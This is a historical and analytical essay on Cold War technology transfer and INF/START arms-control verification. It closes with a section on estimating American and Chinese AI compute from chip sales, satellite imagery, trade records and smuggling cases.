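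The National Academies panel acknowledged that its conclusion rested partly on an absence of evidence. American intelligence had only recently begun to study technology losses systematically, and tracing an idea from a journal article to a Soviet missile would be extremely difficult. Intelligence officials also expected Moscow to pay more attention to universities. The Pentagon reported in 1985 that the number of American academic centers on Soviet target lists had risen from about 20 to more than 60. Even so, the scientific and academic collectors accounted for only about 5 percent of the acquisitions the Soviets valued most, which supports the panel's conclusion.

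The panel thought that restrictions would slow American science and weaken the training of scientists, while a determined collector could find the same information elsewhere. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy". University research should stay unrestricted, it said, unless it met four conditions:

- The technology was developing quickly and moving rapidly from science to application.
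- It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Acquiring it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The Soviet Union could not get it from a country with weaker controls.

For work that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the government could keep certain foreign nationals off a project and ask for 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript. The university would still decide whether to publish.

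The 1985 Pentagon paper suggested screening public databases to keep sensitive government information out, but conceded that this might hold back American research. Three days after its release, Reagan issued NSDD-189, a directive that largely followed the Corson panel. It kept federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", defining it as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Where national security required control, the government would use classification (White House, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, 1985). Agencies had to consider classification before awarding funds, so researchers would usually know the rules before they started.

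NSDD-189 left existing laws in force, including export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive's text and cover memorandum left a loophole. The directive did not prevent the government from classifying more research. It mainly made officials choose between classifying work and leaving it alone.

American scientists also benefited from Soviet research. The Soviet Union was strong in plasma physics and the physics of solids and liquids, and exchanges in these fields produced important results for both countries. According to Deutch and colleagues, American participants in exchanges also brought back significant information about Soviet military technology. The best-known American use of a Soviet publication was in aircraft design. In 1962 the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating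 how radio waves scatter from the edges of an object. The US Air Force translated his work in 1971, and Lockheed engineers later used the method in designing an aircraft that radar could hardly detect.

### What copying did for Soviet industry

American officials said the collection was working. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. It attributed the change mainly to the purchase, often illegal, of more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, gave Congress a similar figure for the lead in 1984 but dated the 10–12-year gap to the mid-1960s. If Perle was right, the gap had taken about twice as long to narrow.

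The Pentagon paper also explained why the improvement might not last. To copy a chip, engineers had to trace its connections, understand how they worked together and master the manufacturing steps. Newer chips had hundreds of thousands of connections, so each generation would take longer to copy. Copying can begin only once the original exists, so if it takes four years, the copy is four years behind when it is finished. By then, the original's designers have usually moved on to a newer chip.

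Documents were also a poor substitute for experience. Soviet basic science was good, but Soviet industry struggled to turn laboratory devices into reliable, mass-produced products. The National Academies observed that people usually acquire this kind of know-how by working alongside those who already have it. They added that compartmentalization among Soviet scientists and engineers may have slowed the spread of the collected information. This fits Kantrowitz's argument that secrecy damages a country's own technology.

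Copying may also have discouraged original work, because Soviet rules required officials to compare every major project with the best Western technology before approving it. But copying was probably not the main reason that Soviet industry lagged. Hanson notes in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that other late-developing countries also drew part of their growth from foreign technology. The Pentagon paper attributed the continuing Soviet dependence on Western technology to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, isolation from the West and "excessive secrecy", all of which would have held back Soviet designers even if they had copied nothing.

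The collection effort helped the Soviet Union build particular weapons, such as fighters with radars based on the F-18's, and let its military keep up in more fields than its civilian economy could have supported. It did much less for the industries that had to produce the next generation of technology. In 1994 Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote that the Soviet Union had trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had never built a supercomputer of its own.

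## The Soviet opening and the INF and START treaties

In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign officers inspect military exercises on its territory and gave up the right to refuse them. The agreement, which 35 countries reached in Stockholm, covered large exercises in Europe. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019), an official Pentagon history completed in 1993, describes how modest the agreement was. Each team had four members, and a country outside the inspected country's alliance could make only one inspection there a year. Five inspections took place in 1987, one of them by the United States.

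In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on whether a test ban needed three or seven inspections a year. In December 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which allowed more than 340 inspections in its first year.

### Seismologists, congressmen and a joint test

In July 1986, shortly before the Stockholm agreement, a team of private American seismologists set up instruments near Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometers from the main Soviet nuclear test site. They came under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, promoted the project in Moscow.

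Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and wanted Washington to do the same, so American seismologists who could show that a ban could be monitored were useful to him. They wanted to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which they needed to know to estimate the size of an explosion reliably from its tremor. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the authorities made them switch off their instruments during the explosions.

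The two governments went further in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had never ratified it, and the Reagan administration doubted that distant seismometers could measure explosions accurately enough to enforce it. It preferred to lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the explosion's power. This method required each government to let foreigners work beside a live nuclear device. Soviet scientists used it to measure an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists used it to measure a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Both countries also recorded the explosions with seismometers to compare the two methods. They agreed on verification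 rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

In September 1987 Moscow also let American congressmen and experts visit the half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk. In *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military*, a study for the Pentagon, Tsypkin (1990) doubts that they learned much. Some noticed poor workmanship and said the building did not look strong enough for a radar meant to direct a battle, but neither observation settled whether the radar broke the missile-defense treaty. Those who concluded that it did relied on its location and the direction it faced, which American satellites had shown years earlier. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989.

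### Who in Moscow wanted inspectors

Gorbachev and a few civilians around him, mainly Shevardnadze and the party official Alexander Yakovlev, pushed for the opening. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled that Gorbachev pounded on the table at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 and said that verification would be essential (Los Angeles Times, *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.*, 1987).

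Gorbachev inherited a military policy that had backfired. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded from late 1983 by deploying American cruise missiles and Pershing IIs, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Tsypkin writes that they threatened Soviet command centers and leaders. The Soviet Union needed a treaty to get them removed, and Washington would not sign one without inspections. The National Security Archive (2019), which has published Soviet and American records of the talks, reports that the Soviet military supported the treaty because it would remove this threat, although many officers objected to including shorter-range missiles.

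Yakovlev's memorandum to Gorbachev of 25 February 1987 dealt mostly with politics. Until then, Moscow had refused to sign an INF agreement unless Washington also accepted limits on strategic weapons and missile defense. Yakovlev recommended dropping that condition. He argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major initiative could produce a treaty before he left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a new offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day.

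Vladimir Rubanov, a department head at a KGB research institute, made a broader case against secrecy in a 1988 article. He criticized the Soviet "cult of secrecy" for protecting the bureaucracy and undermining public trust. He also wrote that a lack of information about Soviet forces helped Western opponents of disarmament speed up the arms race, as had happened during the missile-gap scare. He thought greater openness in science would eventually strengthen the Soviet military because technology would advance faster. Kantrowitz made a similar argument about democracies a year later. But Rubanov still considered some state secrets legitimate, and he wanted "equal secrecy" between the Soviet Union and the major Western powers.

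These ideas were part of glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of greater public openness. In military affairs it meant foreign inspections, some published figures on spending and weapons, and press criticism of problems such as the hazing of conscripts. Most senior officers disliked it. In 1989 the defense ministry's newspaper ran an article titled "Perestroika, Glasnost ... Espionage", which listed INF verification among the activities American intelligence was exploiting.

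### Washington's second thoughts

On 12 March 1987 the United States proposed that inspectors be able to visit any suspicious site in the other country at short notice, with no right of refusal. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*) that each country would also station about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's missile plants and bases. In principle, Soviet inspectors could demand to see CIA headquarters, but one official expected them to hold back because the Americans would then ask to see KGB headquarters. Few officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package.

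American officials had long been uneasy about relying on inspection. A CIA (1985) note to the agency's leaders asked why anyone would want an agreement that depended on inspectors with a hostile state so "neurotic about secrecy and deception". Now Moscow might agree to inspection. Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary, argued that the United States had more to learn from access because it was the more open society. Walter Slocombe, a defense official under Carter, agreed that the benefits were almost all American but considered inspection "vastly overrated". Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, saw no point in searching for hidden weapons, because inspectors could never be sure they had found everything, however many secret sites they opened.

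Gorbachev told Shultz in Moscow on 14 April that he would accept more verification than the Americans were ready for. The National Security Archive says that Soviet acceptance of inspection at "any time and place" surprised them. The draft treaty that Soviet negotiators presented two weeks later suggests that Gorbachev had offered more in conversation than they put on paper. It left out inspections of suspect sites and inspections to check each side's initial declarations, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988). In other places it went further than the American plan, for instance by including private factories and American bases in other countries. The agency prepared its history for a Senate that was about to consider the treaty, and it credits American persistence throughout, but its description of the Soviet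 draft is specific.

In July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all the missiles worldwide. Until then, the plan had been for each side to keep 100 warheads. The following month, the United States cut back its inspection plan. A State Department spokeswoman, Phyllis Oakley, denied that this was a retreat, saying a complete ban was easier to police than a limit. Other officials told the Los Angeles Times that the changes removed provisions Moscow could have used for spying (*U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*). Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger worried that Soviet inspectors would collect American technology unrelated to the treaty, and allied governments had questions about inspections on their territory.

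Oakley had a point. Under a ban, any missile an inspector finds is a violation, whereas under a limit the inspector has to work out whether it exceeds the permitted number. But a hidden missile is equally hard to find under either. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was franker in its confidential account than in its public one, explaining that Washington had weighed what it might learn from suspect-site inspections against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property, and had settled for less than "anywhere, anytime".

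Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation in the early 1980s, defended this decision in December 1987. In a speech reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said that only unlimited inspection offered any hope of ruling out hidden missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in American interests. He thought the risk acceptable because the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train crews to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing.

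The final treaty restricted inspections to places that the two governments had declared, so inspectors could confirm the listed missiles but could not search elsewhere for more. This left the Soviet count of SS-20s open to dispute. In February 1988 a New York City Tribune story in the same CIA file, citing unnamed sources, reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the SS-20 force, which Moscow had declared at 650 missiles.

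In August 1987, the US government was reducing its own demands for inspection. It had to protect commercial technology, respect the legal rights of private owners and consult its allies. Senator Dale Bumpers thought Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants. In its argument that same month, the Heritage Foundation had assumed that Soviet government secrecy would be the obstacle to adequate inspection.

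### How the INF inspections worked

The INF Treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The missile totals below come from the National Security Archive and the site counts from Harahan.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed, range 1,000–5,500 km | 889 | 677 |
| Missiles destroyed, range 500–1,000 km | 957 | 169 |
| Sites open to inspection at the start | 130 | 31 |
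| Plant with resident foreign inspectors | Votkinsk | Magna, Utah |

Verification began with a data exchange. Each government listed its missiles and launchers, with their locations and technical characteristics, and supplied photographs and site diagrams. SALT II had produced only totals. Soviet negotiators put off discussing the format for months, then delivered their figures in four installments between 26 October and 2 December 1987, six days before the signing. The photographs mattered because, according to the Los Angeles Times, the United States had never seen an SS-20.

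Each side then checked the other's lists through baseline inspections. From 1 July 1988, each had 60 days to send ten-person teams to the declared sites, which included Soviet sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and American sites in five West European countries. The first American team went to an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. The same day, 50 Soviet inspectors landed in California on their way to a former cruise missile plant in San Diego, an Army depot in Colorado and other sites.

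Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. Crews blew them up, burned their fuel or crushed them, and cut cruise missiles apart. Each side could destroy up to 100 of its longer-range missiles by launching them, but only in the first six months. The Americans had objected that flight data could help keep a secret force reliable, so the treaty banned telemetry during these launches except for unencrypted signals needed for safety. Before destroying a missile, each side removed and kept its nuclear device. Washington had wanted this partly because verifying the destruction of nuclear devices would have been very difficult.

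Over the next 13 years, each side could make 10 to 20 short-notice inspections a year to check that no missiles had returned. Soviet negotiators first wanted enough warning to prepare a site, and thought inspectors should only count what their hosts showed them. They eventually accepted a few hours' notice and the inspectors' right to look inside any structure or container at the site big enough to hold a banned missile, stage or launcher. Escorts accompanied the inspectors throughout.

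The United States had dropped permanent monitoring at factory gates from its plan in August, because a complete ban seemed to make it unnecessary. In October, however, Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not ban. The Soviet Union assembled SS-25s at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where it had also assembled SS-20s. Moscow therefore proposed that American inspectors live there and check what left the plant. In return, Soviet inspectors could monitor the Hercules plant in Magna, which had made stages for the Pershing II.

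Under the INF Treaty, each side could keep 30 inspectors at the other's plant. The inspectors monitored the gate around the clock, could take X-ray-like images of every missile canister that left, and could open eight canisters a year to measure the stages inside. Lifflander (2012) recalls in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* that the Soviet team in Utah checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The post at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk was more useful for verification, because the resemblance between two Soviet missiles gave the Soviets a specific way to cheat. Votkinsk was also in an area that had been closed to foreigners.

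Up to six times a year, the United States could ask a Soviet SS-25 base to open the sliding roofs of its garages and bring out the missiles, so that it could look for SS-20s among them by satellite.

The two countries conducted more than 230 inspections in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. That was about two-thirds of the number the treaty permitted. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 in May 1991, bringing the total to 654, four more than the figure in the Tribune's story.

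Soviet inspectors could still pick up secrets unrelated to the treaty. Krepon called this "collateral intelligence collection" in the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door*. Both militaries feared it, and Weinberger's warning about Soviet inspectors was much like the complaint about American inspectors in the Soviet defense ministry's newspaper.

### What START added

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, reduced long-range nuclear forces but did not abolish them, so inspectors had to help check numbers as well as look for banned missiles. Bunn (1990) wrote in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that the treaty would bring wide-ranging declarations and inspections to the two countries' strategic forces for the first time.

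SALT II had relied on flight tests to count warheads. START instead let each side declare a number of warheads for each type of missile, and inspectors could look at the front of selected missiles to check that they carried no more than the declared number. Inspectors could not take a warhead apart or study its design. The host could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them.

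START also replaced SALT II's disputed rule on encrypted telemetry, under which the United States had to prove that a particular signal mattered for verification. Each side now had to broadcast its test data without encryption, apart from limited exceptions, and then give the other a recording and the information needed to interpret it.

Equal telemetry rules reveal more about whichever country is testing new missiles. When the United States and Russia negotiated New START, signed in 2010, that country was Russia. It resisted continuing the full telemetry exchange, and the new treaty limited the exchange to five tests a year.

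Nitze had reported in December 1987 that Moscow accepted suspect-site inspections for START in principle. The final treaty allowed them only at a few named plants, and the host could refuse requests to visit other places. START's limits were far more complex than the INF ban, but the treaty did not revive the American proposal of March 1987. Graybeal and Krepon (1988), in *Beware the Trojan Horse of INF 'Inspections'*, had noted that both critics and supporters of the INF Treaty were calling for far more sweeping inspections before anyone had tried the new system.

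### Did glasnost make the treaties possible?

The INF Treaty came before most of the openness that glasnost brought to Soviet military affairs. Until August 1990, Soviet newspapers needed a military censor's approval to print anything about the armed forces. When Gorbachev agreed to inspections in 1987, he agreed to let American officers see bases that Soviet journalists could not freely describe. The treaty required him to open particular places to a foreign government, but he did not have to give his own public the same information.

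Economic strain is part of the explanation, because it gave Soviet leaders a reason to seek a settlement. Tsypkin thinks Gorbachev wanted economic cooperation with the West and knew he would get little of it while the Soviet military looked so threatening. The Center for History and New Media at George Mason University attributes Gorbachev's later troop cuts partly to an economy that could no longer support such large forces. But Soviet leaders did not all respond to economic trouble in the same way. The economy was already in trouble under Yuri Andropov, whose delegation walked out of the INF talks in 1983. While he was in office, the government also adopted laws that discouraged Soviet citizens from helping foreigners or sharing even unclassified professional information with them.

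American concessions explain less of the Soviet opening. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow gave up 239 of its new SS-23s even though it maintained that their range was only 400 kilometers, which would have put them outside the treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* counts the SS-23 among the Soviet military's most advanced systems. An article on the START talks, *Negotiating Primacy*, argues that START also followed American ideas about which weapons were dangerous and left many of the most advanced American weapons relatively free of limits. The narrower American inspection plan may have made the INF Treaty easier to finish, but Gorbachev had already offered extensive access.

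American pressure explains the Soviet opening better than American generosity does. The Pershing IIs gave Moscow a reason to negotiate, since a treaty could remove them, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credits their deployment and NATO's unity with bringing the Soviet Union back to the talks. But Andropov had walked out over the same missiles, so their effect depended on who led the country.

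Some Soviet reformers argued that satellites had made much of their country's secrecy pointless, so it had less to lose than before by admitting inspectors. But satellites could not have replaced the inspectors, because the SS-20 traveled by road. The Los Angeles Times reported in March 1987 that even better satellites could not guarantee catching a government that cheated with mobile missiles.

Gorbachev and his advisers most likely decided that removing the Pershings and improving relations with the West mattered more than secrecy about these missiles. Economic trouble and the American deployment gave them strong reasons to do so, and glasnost made the decision easier to defend at home. The Soviet Union was able to accept foreign inspectors without first becoming an open society.

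### What stayed hidden

Tsypkin found that Moscow usually showed visitors what Western intelligence already knew about or would soon discover. In 1989 Americans toured a command center for the SS-11, an aging missile that the Soviet Union was retiring, but their hosts would not discuss any other type. At the Sevastopol naval base, an admiral gave a congressional delegation details of a new aircraft carrier, but the Pentagon had published most of them two years earlier. When the delegation then asked to see the shipyard building the carrier, Moscow refused.

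Some visits were more useful than Tsypkin's pattern suggests. The Pentagon had described a laser at the Sary Shagan test range as capable of damaging American satellites. Americans who saw it in July 1989 found old computers and fairly primitive equipment, and concluded that it could not. They could not learn what was in the neighboring buildings, and Moscow turned down a request to visit another laser site near Dushanbe. Still, a guided tour could correct an exaggerated estimate, which was useful to both countries.

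The defense budget Moscow published in 1989 also appeared to leave out some military training and probably the costs of shelters and command posts for a nuclear war. Military censors still worked for the General Staff, and the head of its map department defended keeping some eighteenth-century maps secret. Arms industry executives, senior officers and party officials dominated the Soviet parliament's new committee on defense and state security, which told the public nothing of substance.

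Tsypkin concluded that the United States could not be certain of Soviet compliance until the Soviet public had a right to know about military matters. He expected habit, self-interest and confusion to cause most of the trouble, and did not think the military was using glasnost to cover a grand deception. He also warned that a change of government could undo much of the progress.

Two cases support his doubts about relying on foreign inspections alone. In March 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, East Germany disclosed that it had its own SS-23 missiles, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. Moscow said it had transferred the missiles before signing the INF Treaty, but it had not told the Americans during the talks. Inspectors had missed the missiles because the treaty gave them no right to search those countries' armed forces. The second case is the offensive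 biological weapons program that Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, which had continued while American inspectors were living at Votkinsk.

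## Estimating American and Chinese AI compute from public sources

American inspectors at Votkinsk could check missile canisters as they left the factory. Nobody has a similar right at a foreign chip plant or data center, so outsiders estimating a country's AI compute must rely mostly on published sources, as the Yale academics did in 1951. AI compute is the stock of specialized chips available to train and run AI models. By 2026, several research groups were publishing estimates for the United States and China.

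Public estimates of AI compute mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research organization that produces many of the public figures, calculates a chip's H100e by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the number for an H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

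The H100-equivalent (H100e) can mislead because it reflects a chip's rated speed and ignores memory and software. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. These count as only 224,000 H100e, yet an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate the newsletter ChinaTalk published in spring 2026.

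### Sales, filings and permits

A national estimate usually starts with chip makers' sales. Epoch AI adds up the output of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, then assigns the chips to owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' research and press reports. By the end of 2025 the world total was about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned more than 70 percent of this, and Google alone owned about 5 million H100e. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, or about one million H100e, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

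Other kinds of evidence help to locate the chips and check the totals.

| Evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales | Quarterly accounts of listed companies | Foreign makers' accounts, reports from some Chinese makers, analysts' estimates for Huawei |
| Capital spending | Filings by the big cloud companies | Filings by listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, but not by privately held ByteDance or Huawei |
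| Building and power permits | Local building permits, air-quality permits for generators, utility filings | Local government notices |
| Satellite images | Available commercially | Available commercially |
| Customs data | Published | Published |
| Procurement notices | Federal contracts, except classified ones | Notices from universities and state bodies |
| Court cases | Indictments and plea deals | Little use, since selling restricted chips is legal there |

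Some Chinese sources have become harder to reach. In 2023 the academic database CNKI cut foreign subscribers off from theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, and the financial data company Wind stopped giving company registration records to some of its foreign subscribers. Chinese supercomputer centers have also largely stopped entering their newest machines in the Top500, the international ranking of supercomputers.

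In Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group in Washington, found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. The records prove that restricted chips reach such buyers, but a count of 56 chips is almost no help in estimating the national total.

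Known data centers account for only part of each country's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a public dataset that covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned construction because it had too little information.

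Analysts can use customs records to estimate where chips end up, as opposed to who owns them. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, where the finished silicon is enclosed, so analysts can follow shipments from there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs data and estimates of Chinese production to place 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share was higher by number of chips, at 18 percent, because many of its chips are weaker models.

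All these totals go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs, twice what Chinese companies had acquired through official channels by the end of 2025.

### Two ways to check OpenAI

Estimates for American companies are easier to check because several disclosures often cover the same thing. OpenAI, for example, reported that its computing capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of server draws to convert this to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

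A separate method divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the hourly price of renting a chip, which gave an estimate of 1.64 million, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Both methods could be wrong, but they rely on different records and would have to be wrong in similar ways.

Anthropic has published less about its power capacity. Epoch AI took its figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic from a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote to investors. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allowed a wider margin of error. It could also compare the memo with reported spending and with the size of an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses.

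### A campus in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track the construction of Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, near the city of Hohhot. The analysts judged that a building was operating when it looked complete and its cooling fans left colored streaks, a sign that they were turning. Parked cars and water vapor above the cooling towers were further clues. For one building, the analysts used a local government notice that it had passed a completion step in September 2026.

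The amount of cooling equipment indicates that the computers could use about 170 megawatts of power by August 2026. Assuming the buildings hold two types of Huawei chip, this is equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips.

The weakest part of the estimate is the choice of chip, because a data center, like a missile silo, looks much the same from above whatever it contains. With the mix of Nvidia chips that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI, about 945 H100e per megawatt, the same 170 megawatts would support about 160,000 H100e, or twice as many. SALT II used a counting rule for warheads, but no similar rule exists for data centers.

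### ChinaTalk's 2.8 million

ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent in other countries.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
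| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk based its figures for legal purchases mostly on Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's and AMD's sales. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese compute, and ChinaTalk also counted nine smaller Chinese makers that Epoch AI's world total leaves out. For smuggled and rented chips, it ran simulations that repeatedly drew a value for each unknown from a plausible range.

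A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods involve enough guesswork that it may be partly luck. ChinaTalk was confident only that its estimate was within a factor of ten of the true total.

The range of 1.8 to 4.8 million runs from about the sum of the four low figures to about the sum of the four high ones. All four estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the true 90 percent range is narrower than ChinaTalk's unless the errors in the estimates are closely linked.

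The total also includes chips that Chinese companies rent but do not control. A chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Malaysia, for example, is Chinese in ChinaTalk's count but American in a count based on ownership. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure falls to about 1.8 million.

### Smuggled chips

The main evidence on smuggling comes from American prosecutors and journalists. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz collected public allegations of diverted or missing chips through 2025, covering the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of this total. In one, prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, though Nvidia could account for only about 86,000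 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

Juniewicz then made two estimates of the full total. The first assumed that investigators and reporters had found between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e. The second multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the likely volume each one handled, which gave 700,000 H100e. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

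That range is narrower than either estimate's range because averaging lets some of their errors cancel. But both estimates depend heavily on press reports, sometimes about the same chips, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. A single event can also shift an estimate considerably. When ChinaTalk added the Supermicro case to its own simulation, its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

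Trade records from Malaysia provide evidence that depends less on investigators. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers with the same value per H100e as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the median smuggling estimate.

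The larger number came from Chinese customs. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so Chinese importers probably had less reason to disguise them than Malaysian exporters did. Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025 under pressure from Washington. In October 2026 Malaysian officials announced that they had stopped a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). A false label like this would keep the goods out of Malaysia's figures for server exports.

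A trade gap does not prove smuggling, however, because two countries' records rarely match. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that China records where goods were made, while exporters record where they are sending them. A server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia would therefore count as Taiwanese in China, so the Malaysian gap may miss some smuggled servers. The gap may also include ordinary servers that are legal to export. To tell smuggled servers from ordinary ones, Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

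One estimate is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 945 H100e per megawatt, this would be about 1.4 million H100e, near the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025. But the estimate covers most of another year of smuggling and relies partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells.

### The ministry's 1,882 exaflops

On 22 April 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). *The Dark Pool*, an issue of the newsletter China AI Dispatch, brought the figure to English-language readers. It does not give the numerical precision of the operations, which matters because chips can perform more operations per second when each number has fewer bits.

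Chinese statistics on AI computing usually assume 16-bit operations. An H100 can perform 989 trillion of these per second, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The conversion is therefore:

1,882 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 million H100e

If the ministry meant 8-bit operations, the divisor would be 1,979 trillion and the answer about 950,000. Epoch AI defines its unit with 8-bit operations, but this barely affects the first calculation if both its numbers are for 16-bit operations. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, for example, counts as about three-quarters of an H100 at either precision.

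At 16-bit precision, the official figure is close to the outside estimates. ChinaTalk's count without rented chips is 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is roughly a third of its estimate for China, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e. An earlier official figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e, is also close. It comes from a Chinese government speech that a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to.

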